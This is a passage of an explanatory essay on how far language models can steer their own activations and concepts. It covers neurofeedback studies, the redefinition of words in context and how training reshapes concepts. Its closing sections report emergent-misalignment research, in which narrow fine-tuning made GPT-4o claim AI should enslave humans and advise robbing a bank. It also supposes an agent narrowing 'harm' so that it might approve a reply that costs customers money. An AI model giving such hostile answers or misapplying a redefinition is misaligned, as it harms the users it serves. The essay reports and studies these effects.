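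Lindsey's results suggest a more specific reason. The benchmark measures Temporal Control and Coverage at a fixed point 90 percent of the way through the network. If newer open models resemble newer Claude models, a concept they represent silently may have faded by that point. Qwen 3.6 27B fits this pattern. It has a clear Engage score at its best layer but scores almost nothing on the two measures taken near the output. A low score may therefore partly reflect a better separation between representing a word and preparing to output it.

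The effect also appears in tasks harder than copying. When Gemma 3 27B had to factor polynomials while thinking about a concept, the concept remained more active than usual, although on the hardest problems the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The model's accuracy fell from 96 percent on the easiest problems to 11 percent on the hardest, but thinking about the concept did not make its answers less accurate.

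Kowalski and colleagues also tested versions of two Olmo models from different stages of training. S was between 0.09 and 0.23 early in the initial training on text, about 0.38 at the end of it, and 0.40 to 0.42 after chat training. As far as the researchers know, nobody trained any of the 25 models to control its activations. Most of the increase in S came before chat training, whereas Macar and colleagues found that the larger Olmo model could detect injected concepts only after a late stage of chat training. This fits Lindsey's view that controlling activations and detecting injected concepts probably depend on very different mechanisms.

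### Feedback from a score

In the benchmark, the researcher tells the model which concept to engage. Neurofeedback experiments omit this instruction. In a typical human experiment, a participant lies in a brain scanner and tries to make a circle on a screen as large as possible. The circle's size depends on some pattern in her brain activity, but nobody tells her which one. Over many trials, people can learn to produce the pattern.

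In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They chose a direction in a model's activation space and gave the model up to 256 example sentences, each labeled 0 or 1 according to how far the model's own activations for that sentence extended along the direction. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers supplied an unrelated sentence as its reply, so the model could only change how it processed the words.

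One of the directions came from a probe that separates descriptions of moral and immoral behavior. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. When asked to shift their activations, models did so most strongly along the moral direction. They did better with high-variance components than with low-variance ones, and they improved with more examples. The effects were much smaller when the model did not write the sentence itself. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can control their activations, but only along a small share of the available directions.

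This control was not very specific, because requests aimed at one direction also moved others. High-variance components usually moved less in response to requests aimed at them than to requests aimed at other directions. This may mean that something was wrong with how requests were linked to components, or with how the components were labelled.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could succeed without any access to its activations. If the sentences labeled 1 are about helping people and those labeled 0 are about cheating them, the model can follow the pattern by writing another sentence about helping people. Its activations will then shift along the moral direction because of what the sentence says. Supplying the reply doesn't remove the problem, since the model may have been preparing to write a moral sentence, and that preparation may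 show in its activations. Lindsey makes the same criticism and accepts that it also applies to his own test, even though he tells the model to write nothing about the word.

Aoki and colleagues therefore gave the model no examples. It had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score it was supposed to maximize. The score came from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, but the prompt didn't explain this. In one kind of session the score rose with the probe's probability, and in the other it fell, so a probability of 0.7 that the sentence was positive gave a score of 70 in the first kind and 30 in the second. If the model could use the scores, the probability should end up higher in the first kind of session.

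The researchers tested four models at five depths on three sets of sentences. In each case they looked at both the probe and the model's own answers about the sentence, such as whether it was positive or negative, which made 120 combinations. Of these, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction after correction for the number of tests. But all the differences were less than half a standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen session with one scoring rule would therefore come out ahead of one with the opposite rule at most about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the rule made no difference.

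More than half of the significant results came from sentences about sentiment, where 24 of 40 combinations passed the test, compared with 8 of 40 for truth. This may be because a high score is good news, and a conversation full of good news makes the model represent a neutral sentence as more positive. The sentiment probe's output would then move in the expected direction without the model having learned to control anything. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the four models showed no reliable control, but add that failing the test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability.

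### Separating the writer from the subject

Aoki and colleagues showed that a simpler explanation of Ji-An's results was possible, but not that it was correct. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by splitting the task into two roles. The writer produces a new sentence on each turn and sees a score computed from the activations of the subject, which reads the conversation. The writer and subject can be the same model or different models.

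A model that improves its own score may have learned from the conversation which kinds of sentences score well, as an outsider could. It may have used access to its activations to choose better sentences, or it may have changed how it processes sentences, regardless of who wrote them. If access to its activations helps a model choose sentences, the sentences it writes for itself should score better than those an equally skilled outsider writes for it.

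The researchers used 42 scores, most of which would be hard to guess from the text, such as measures of how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. They scaled each score so that a typical sentence gets 50 points and the scores of 98 percent of ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its scores an average of 24 points further in the requested direction than in sessions where it saw random numbers. The difference was 11 points for Qwen 3.5 27B and no more than about one point for three other models.

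But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts. The researchers used pairs of different models to estimate each model's skill as a writer and its susceptibility as a subject, and these estimates were enough to predict how well it would do on its own. Changes in how Gemma and Qwen process sentences can't explain the results either, because these two models' scores didn't move when weaker models wrote the sentences. So at least part of the improvement must have come from learning which sentences score well.

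To test for changes in processing alone, Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence, as Aoki and colleagues had done. They inserted it as the model's reply for 30 turns and told the model to make the score either as high or as low as possible. Scores can drift as a conversation gets longer, and real scores may affect a model differently from random ones for reasons unrelated to its goal. The researchers remove both influences with a measure they call the objective difference:

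effect = score with real feedback − score with random feedback

objective difference = effect when maximizing − effect when minimizing

Suppose that after 30 turns, a model told to maximize the score averages 52.0 with real feedback and 51.0 with random feedback, so the effect of real feedback is 1.0. When told to minimize the score, the model averages 50.1 with real feedback and 50.9 with random feedback, an effect of −0.8. The objective difference is 1.0 − (−0.8) = 1.8 points. If real feedback had raised the score by one point under both instructions, the objective difference would be zero, because the model would not have been responding to its goal.

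The largest objective difference among the ten models was 1.8 points, for Qwen 3.5 27B. The difference was 1.1 points for Qwen 3.6 27B and 0.4 for Gemma 4 31B, and the other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The 1.8-point difference means an average shift of 0.9 points for each instruction, compared with 11 points when the same model wrote its own sentences. The effect in the two Qwen models appeared within a few turns and lasted for the rest of the session, so it is probably not noise. But Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently depending on its goal, and with effects this small even a slight difference could matter.

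### Named concepts and unnamed directions

Qwen 3.6 27B was tested in both the benchmark and the neurofeedback experiment. In the benchmark, when told to think about a named concept, it raised the projection by 3.27 standard deviations at its best layer. In the neurofeedback experiment, where it was given a fixed sentence and a score, its objective difference was 1.1 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations if the scores follow a bell curve. The comparison is rough because the benchmark uses the best layer and the neurofeedback experiment averages over many scores, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

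A prompt that contains the word "bread" already activates the network's representation of bread. When the model copies the sentence, its attention components can carry that information from the instruction to the new tokens. The model needs only the word for this. It doesn't need information about which direction represents bread or how active that direction is, just as a person can think about bread without knowing anything about her neurons.

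A score provides no such starting point. The model would have to vary its processing, identify which variations were followed by higher scores, and repeat them. In a fixed-sentence session, it gets at most 50 numbers to learn from, while a single activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries. The model may also process the same sentence in nearly the same way each time, which would leave it too little variation to learn from. A person in a scanner, by contrast, can imagine a beach on one trial and an argument on the next.

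The moral direction in Ji-An and colleagues' experiment falls between these cases. No one named it, but the examples made it easy to guess, and the models controlled it better than any of the principal components. The three neurofeedback studies therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Models can engage a concept if they can tell from the text which one it is, but they can hardly do so if they have to find it from its effect on a score.

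This explanation doesn't easily account for one of Baldelli and colleagues' results. In half of their conditions, they told the model what the score measured. This made no difference to the two Qwen models, although Gemma's small effect at the end of the session appeared only when it was told. For 36 of the 42 scores, the description was too technical to suggest anything to think about, but the other six came from probes for sentiment, morality and truth, which a model could presumably have thought about. To test whether naming the concept makes the difference, researchers could show a model a score for one of the benchmark's own concepts, such as bread, without naming it.

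### Following an instruction and being primed

When people read a word, related ideas become more active in their minds even if nobody asks them to think about it. Psychologists call this priming. If the same happened in a model, mentioning aquariums would be enough to activate its representation of them, and the instruction to think about them would have no effect.

But priming alone can't explain the main result, because the instruction not to think about aquariums also mentions them. Lindsey also tested whether the positive or negative wording could explain the difference. Opus 4.1 showed much smaller differences, or none, between "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", and between statements that aquariums do or don't exist. It also responded less when the reward depended on whether the user thought about the word. The model evidently distinguishes being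 told to think about something from reading a statement about it, and its own task from the user's.

Lindsey points out that models control their activations in a trivial sense, since a model's weights determine its activations. Changing them on instruction goes further, but it's closer to being controllable than to having control. The user chooses the concept and when the model should think about it, as in the conversations that Soatto and colleagues analyze. A model that thinks about any concept on request has not judged any of them to be useful. The version with a reward comes slightly closer to the source test, because the model has to infer what it should do, but the prompt still supplies both the concept and the reason to think about it.

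Baldelli and colleagues mention a case in which a model had to work out for itself which representation to activate. Anthropic researchers asked the model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, and its activations represented the correct number, though nobody had told it that number. The model still activated that representation because the researchers had asked it to count.

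### What happens when a model should not think of something

In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that people told not to think about a white bear can end up thinking about it more. Several researchers have looked for the same effect in language models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a forbidden concept became more accessible immediately after models were told to avoid it. Distracting text strengthened the effect when it was long or related to the concept, while repetition helped the models suppress the concept.

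Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained probes to recover concepts that Llama 3.1 8B had avoided mentioning. At the last token, the probe's probability for a concept was up to 0.28 higher after an instruction to avoid it than after a similar prompt without the concept. This difference peaked in the first few layers and then shrank. When they averaged over all tokens, the difference was larger and persisted through most of the network, but this average may partly reflect the instruction itself, which contains the forbidden word. The probes could still recover the concept when the prompt described it without naming it.

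Kowalski and colleagues found less activation of the forbidden concept. In most of their models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the concept was no more active than when the prompt had not mentioned it. They measured activation only in the copied sentence, so an active representation elsewhere in the prompt would not affect their result.

The result also depends on the measure. Lindsey uses cosine similarity, which stayed above its baseline for the forbidden word in most Claude models. Projection, which multiplies cosine similarity by the activation's length, can give a different result. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, cosine similarity with the forbidden concept was above normal, but the activations were shorter, so the projection was close to normal. An activation of length 100 with a cosine of 0.02 has a projection of 2, and so does one of length 80 with a cosine of 0.025, even though the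 second points more toward the concept. Whether the model has suppressed the concept then depends on whether later layers respond to cosine similarity or projection.

None of these tests shows that a model can weaken a concept that is active for a reason other than the instruction. The benchmark's sentences avoid all ten concepts, so a concept such as bread would be barely active without the instruction. At best, the model cancels an effect that the instruction caused. A harder test would ask the model to copy a sentence about a bakery without thinking about bread.

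A model would need this ability to use a definition of "planet" that doesn't require a cleared orbit, because it would have to weaken an association that the word normally activates. People often fail to weaken such associations.

### Raising a concept without moving its boundary

Suppose a model's planet direction gives a score of 3 to a sentence about Saturn, 1 to one about Ceres and 0 to one about bread. If the model thinks about planets while copying these sentences, the scores might rise to 5, 3 and 2. Ceres now scores as high as Saturn did before, but the model hasn't reclassified it, because all three scores rose by the same amount. To revise the concept, the model would have to bring Ceres's score closer to Saturn's while leaving bread's unchanged. None of the experiments measures this kind of change. They show models activating a concept, and only while the instruction or the feedback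 scores remain in the context.

In some human neurofeedback studies, participants train for hours or days, and researchers then test whether the training has changed their judgments, for example whether they now find certain faces more attractive. Ji-An and colleagues note that lasting changes in the connections between neurons play an important part in such training. They compare these changes to updates of a model's weights, which stayed fixed in their own experiments and those that followed.

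## Redefining a concept in the prompt or in the model's own reasoning

A definition of "planet" as any round body that orbits the Sun directly could change which objects the concept covers, unlike an instruction to think about planets. A user can write the definition into the prompt, or the model can write it, for example while reasoning through a problem. Redefining a concept this way is the closest a model comes to what Carnap called explication.

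### How earlier text changes a later word

Only attention moves information from one token position to another. At each position, fixed matrices of weights compute three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. (They share only their names with the keys and values that ROME edits.) When the model reaches a later "planet", attention multiplies the query q at that position by the key k of every token so far. It then adds a mixture of the tokens' values v to the residual stream. Leaving out some scaling and a final matrix, the rule is

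addition = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, with each share a_j proportional to exp(q · k_j)

The shares add up to 1. Suppose there are only three tokens to draw on, and the products are 2 for "round" and 0 for the other two. Then "round" supplies 79 percent of the mixture, and the vector for "planet" carries information from the definition into the next layers.

The model's weight matrices are the same in every conversation, so the word's vector changes only because different tokens come before it. This works the same way whether a user or the model wrote those tokens. A definition can't affect earlier uses of the word, because each position draws only on the text before it.

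Examples in a prompt can also change how a model represents a later word, even without a definition. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how Gemma-2 2B works out a task from examples in its prompt. The model first adds context to its representations of the individual examples, then combines those representations.

### Familiar words in new roles

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), used examples to give familiar words arbitrary new roles. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid and generated long sequences by moving at random from each word to a horizontal or vertical neighbor. Llama 3.1 8B was given only the sequence and had to continue it with a neighbor of the last word. The idea comes from conceptual role semantics, the theory that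 a concept's content is its role in a thinker's reasoning, which implies that a word with a new role has new content.

The researchers averaged the model's recent activations for each word and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. As the sequence grew longer, the plot came to look like the grid. In another version, they arranged the words in a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The representations of these two words were still close together in layer 6 but far apart by layer 26.

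To measure the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the activations of neighboring words, a quantity called Dirichlet energy. Suppose "apple", "sand" and "math" form a line and have the activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The energy is 9 + 25 = 34. If more context moves the activations to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the energy falls to 2. In the experiment, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict.

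Representations of words that were already related were harder to rearrange. Llama normally represents the days of the week in a circle. When the researchers put the days in a shuffled order, the first two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order, so it had evidently learned a new rule for the days even though the old arrangement remained dominant in its activations.

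The grid itself may also be less of a conceptual change than it looks. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that a simple copying mechanism can solve the task. An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention heads, the units that make up an attention component. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Every step in the sequence leads to a neighbor, so the prediction is always correct, even if the model has no representation of a grid.

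Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 90 to 40 percent, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to 30 percent. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85 percent. The grid pattern remained without the induction heads but disappeared without the previous-token heads. This makes sense if the pattern is a by-product of copying. Previous-token heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbor on the grid, so neighbors become more alike. One round of this mixing turned 16 random vectors into a recognizable grid.

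Park and colleagues have some evidence that the pattern does more than this. They shifted the last word's activation along the first two components to another word's average position. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word in 61 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent without the shift. Copying could also explain this result, if the shift makes later layers process "apple" as "sand" and retrieve what followed "sand". But copying doesn't easily explain the timing, because previous-token heads are active from the start, while the grid appears only after a long sequence.

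If a word really has a new role, the model should be able to use that role in another task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). The models continued the sequence well when it was part of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. Their activations reflected the grid at least as well in the second case.

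In a harder test, the models saw the sequence and then up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two rows below it. On the small grid, they applied the rule correctly to a new word at most about 40 percent of the time. For a rule that moves only one row, guessing any known neighbor would be right 33 percent of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some of the models scored above 75 percent. These models could learn the rule but could hardly apply it to a structure they had picked up only from the sequence, a kind of representation that Lepori and colleagues call inert.

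Models that reason in text before answering did better, but not reliably. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had some success when the words formed a line, and almost none when they formed a grid. When the prompt listed the coordinates, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to 128 tokens usually lowered its scores, but turning reasoning off sometimes greatly raised the scores of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The advantage of listing the coordinates suggests that it helps to state a new concept outright when asking a model to reason with it.

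### Following a stated definition

Older models often failed to apply a new definition even when the prompt stated it. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes prompts that redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. The model chooses between 4, which follows the new definition, and 3. The smallest model in every family scored above chance, but in more than half of the families the largest scored at or below chance. The proposed explanation was that larger models are more confident of the usual meaning, which makes it harder to override.

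Programming languages showed the same pattern. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) used Python programs that swap the names of two built-in functions, so that `len` prints a value and `print` measures its length. The correct code for printing the length of x is then `len(print(x))`. Models favored the usual `print(len(x))`, and larger models failed more often.

The strongest current models have overcome this problem, at least on simple questions. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested newer models on 1,244 of the redefinition items from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95 percent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63 percent. These models differ in both training and size, so the scores don't isolate the effect of either.

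A definition has less influence when the model has to do something other than answer a question about it. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave models a new meaning for a word and had them translate sentences containing it. The models used the new meaning in 75 percent of translations overall, with 86 percent when the sentence suited the new meaning and 64 percent when it suited the old one. Replacing "means" with "may mean" in the prompt lowered the overall rate to 57 percent. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found a similar pattern in classification tasks, where models generally followed definitions that clashed with what they had learned but did better when the two agreed.

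Later text can also undo a definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5 14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairs made from 30 words. For example, the model might be told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then complete the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray …". On average, such an instruction raised the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0 to 59 percent and lowered the probability of the usual word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 percent.

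The researchers then inserted one more sentence between the instruction and the test. Adding "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the new meaning, changed little, but adding the ordinary sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more likely completion again. The same kinds of sentences had almost no effect when no redefinition came before them. These results come from one fairly old model, and stronger models may keep using a new definition more reliably. But a long task contains many ordinary uses of a word, and each could move the model back toward the old meaning.

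### A new word instead of a redefined one

Deutsch thought that newly coined terms are easier to control than existing ones, and they seem to be easier for models too. Wu and Xiao wrote questions about the made-up jargon of a trading desk and a restaurant group, without defining the terms. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44 percent of the questions about redefined common words wrong, but only 25 percent of those about invented words, for which it had no existing definition to apply by mistake.

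A researcher can also give a model a new word without defining it in text. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added words to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B. Every token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer. The researchers trained an embedding for each new word by gradient descent and kept all the other weights fixed. Each training prompt ended with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Training made replies with the intended quality more likely and the model's usual replies less likely.

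Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a new word for each of seven simple concepts, such as brevity, flattery and deliberate error, using 2,100 training examples per concept. They scored each word's effect on a scale where 0 percent is the model's usual behavior and 100 percent matches the examples. The average score was 92 percent. Gemma normally wrote about 43 sentences per answer, while the examples of single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word for single-sentence answers scored 98 percent, which works out to about two sentences. The word for long answers scored lowest, at 36 percent.

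Gemma could often describe what its new words meant, although its training had not included descriptions of them. For example, it described the deliberately wrong answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check such descriptions, the researchers replaced the word in the prompt with its description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. Descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Flash compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire scored 83 percent on average, though Gemini may sometimes have relied on the style of the answers instead of their content. The first synonym Gemma gave scored only 25 percent.

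Some synonyms worked for no apparent reason. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 43 sentences to 16. The same request reduced Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. A model can therefore give a description that predicts its behavior but would mislead a reader who took it in its ordinary sense. As with the vector for risk-taking, an accurate description doesn't show that the model has examined the embedding.

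This method of adding a concept does well on several of the tests for control. The new word has the intended effect, even in new conversations that don't define it. The method is also specific in that the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't in the prompt, because none of its other weights have changed. However, people choose the concept, produce the examples and run the training. Hewitt and colleagues also left the new word out of the tokens the model can produce, so the model can't use it in its own reasoning.

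### Notes an agent writes for itself

Many agents can save notes to a file and read them in later sessions. An agent that has settled on a better definition can write it down, and the software can place the file in the context whenever the agent starts work. But the file doesn't change the weights. Unless someone trains the model on its notes, each session starts with the old concept, and the new definition takes effect only when the agent reads it.

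Wu and Xiao tested what happens when a definition exists but the model hasn't seen it, though they didn't test agents with notes. One of their questions concerns a contract in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks, and nothing in that clause indicates that the word has a special meaning. The model had to decide whether the distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it.

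An agent that failed to load its notes would probably make this kind of mistake without noticing. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated 41 percent of its wrong answers about made-up jargon in all ten further attempts. For redefined common words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Software that searches a large collection of notes for relevant passages might also miss the definition. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with contracts, such searches retrieved the definition in only 29 to 44 percent of cases.

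An agent can't necessarily make up for a missing note by writing a new one. On the questions about jargon, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 70 percent without a definition and 97 percent with the original definition. When it wrote its own explanation of the term from general knowledge, it scored only 71 percent, because the explanation corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct answers wrong. An agent should therefore save the exact wording of a definition, along with the task it belongs to. Even that may not be enough, since in real contracts, adding the definition corrected only about half of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors and turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Models wrote most of the questions and answer keys, so some of these errors may be faults in the test.

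### A narrower definition of "harm"

Suppose an agent is sorting 2,000 complaints for a company that makes kitchen appliances. It marks a complaint as involving harm if the customer was injured, lost money or was upset. After 200 complaints it has marked nearly all of them, so the label doesn't help the staff find dangerous products. The agent writes in its notes that "harm" means physical injury for this task, and uses the new definition for the remaining complaints.

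Redefining a concept does well on the target test. The agent picks out the concept by name and has good reason to choose this method, since models usually follow definitions in their context.

The effect is harder to predict. The results on simple questions suggest that a strong model would classify most complaints correctly. But the new definition removes typical features of harm instead of adding new ones, and Fischer's research suggests that people find this kind of change difficult. The complaints will also contain sentences like "This has harmed my credit rating", which use the ordinary, broad sense and could weaken the definition's effect. The agent's inferences are a better check than its labels. If it writes "No harm, so the customer has nothing to complain about", it has returned to the broad sense, because a customer without injuries may still have lost money.

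The redefinition doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage the model's other conversations, but within this one it might be applied where it shouldn't be. If the company's instructions also tell the agent not to harm customers, "harm" should keep its broad meaning there. Otherwise the agent might approve a reply that costs a customer money because nobody would be injured. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* reports that models often used a supplied definition even when told to ignore it, which suggests that a definition can be hard to confine to one purpose.

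The agent depends on its notes to keep using the narrow definition between sessions. If the software doesn't load the notes file when the agent resumes work the next day, the agent will probably go back to marking nearly every complaint, and the two halves of the work will not match.

The agent seems to pass the source test, because it compared the two definitions by how well they served the task. If the company had supplied the narrow definition, the agent would have classified the complaints the same way, but the company would have made the judgment. The text in the context could be identical in both cases, so the difference lies in how it got there. Researchers could test whether the agent's assessment affects its choice by giving it some tasks that the narrow definition suits and others that the broad one suits, and checking whether it switches definitions to match. They could also add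 a clearly worse definition to its notes. If the agent adopted that one just as readily, whoever can write to the notes would have more control over the concept than the agent does.

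## How training by others changes a model's concepts

An agent's notes can change how it uses "harm" for one task, but lasting changes to a model's concepts usually come from training, which others largely control.

### Who decides what at each stage

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict text. The developer's staff choose the text, the loss and the version of gradient descent. The model contributes only the predictions that training corrects. The staff can't consider every concept when they choose the text, so what the model learns about planets, for example, depends mostly on how millions of writers have used the word "planet". This resembles Cappelen's picture of English, except that a developer can leave some uses out of the training text.

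In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts and the replies the model should give. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical recipe, with a loss computed only on the tokens of the assistant's replies, one pass through the examples, and a learning rate of 0.00001. A developer who wanted to widen a model's concept of a planet could include replies that call Ceres a planet. The loss would then penalize the model for calling Ceres a dwarf planet in those replies.

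In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and a grader gives each one a score, called a reward. The grader can be a person, a program that checks answers, or another model. Each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer still chooses the prompts, the grader and the update rule, but the model influences its training more than in the other two stages because it can learn only from replies it has written.

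### A two-answer example

Suppose a model uses "planet" in one of two senses, the astronomers' or a new one that includes every round body orbiting the Sun directly. It uses the new sense with probability p. Training changes p by changing its log-odds:

θ = log(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 when p is one half, negative when it is lower and positive when it is higher.

A grader gives the reward r_new to replies in the new sense and r_old to replies in the old one. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, called policy gradient, each reply moves θ by its reward times the rate at which the logarithm of that reply's probability changes with θ. This rate is 1 − p for the new sense and −p for the old one. Since the model uses the new sense in a fraction p of its replies, the average step, before multiplying by the learning rate, is

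p × r_new × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × r_old × (−p) = p(1 − p)(r_new − r_old)

Suppose a reply earns a reward of 1 if it uses the new sense and 0 if it uses the old, and p is the probability that it uses the new sense. If p is 0.2, the average step is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If p is 0.01, the average step is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about a sixteenth as large, because only one reply in a hundred earns a reward.

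In supervised fine-tuning, if all the example replies use the new sense, the loss is −log p and the step is 1 − p, which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The step is larger when the model uses the new sense less often. With a learning rate of 1, a single supervised step would raise p from 1 percent to 2.6 percent, while an average reinforcement step would raise it to only 1.01 percent.

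For given rewards, the size of the reinforcement step depends on how often the model uses each sense, and its sign depends on which sense earns the higher reward. If the grader preferred the old sense, the step at p = 0.2 would be −0.16. The formula has no term for the model's opinion of either sense. If two models both use the new sense in 20 percent of their replies, the same rewards move them by the same average amount, even if one would defend that sense when asked and the other would criticize it. A model's opinion can affect the step only by changing the replies that the grader sees.

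Current methods are more elaborate than this example. Many compare each reply's reward with the average for the same prompt, but the model still learns from replies it has written. The example's larger simplification is to treat θ as a number that training can change without changing anything else. In a real network, concepts share weights and their directions overlap, so training on one kind of reply can also change many other kinds.

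### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained code with a security flaw and no comment on the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to 20 percent of selected questions unrelated to programming. Some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time.

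Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The researchers had a clear target, and the change was effective and stayed in the weights, but it was far from specific. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that surveyed experts also failed to predict the result. It finds that a model can learn the narrow behavior alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

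Training on the same insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the users in the examples asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect comes from the intention the replies seem to express, not from the code alone. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been through pretraining before this training, so it doesn't require the process that turns models into assistants.

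Training on bad advice causes broad misalignment even more effectively than training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, when a grader rewarded inaccurate replies. A reward is a single number and conveys much less information than a written reply, so Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

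### The features that carry the shift

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They then selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the model was trained on incorrect answers, and steered the model with each one.

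The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character lowers the loss by making the incorrect replies in the training data more likely, but it also makes the model answer other questions badly.

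OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines the features that had weakened, many of which respond to advice and explanations. Restoring the one that had weakened most brought the misalignment score below 1 percent in every fine-tuned model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in open models, where features for sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became stronger and those for refusal and empathy became weaker. But most of the features that changed a lot had no obvious connection to good or bad behavior.

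Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that a change of persona explains the effect. Before fine-tuning each model, they averaged its activations for the training prompts and measured how far its activations for 822 other prompts were from that average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the average. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. They report the best layer for each model, so this figure probably overstates the strength of the correlation a little, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

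Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues also found no single misalignment direction common to all fine-tuned models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent.

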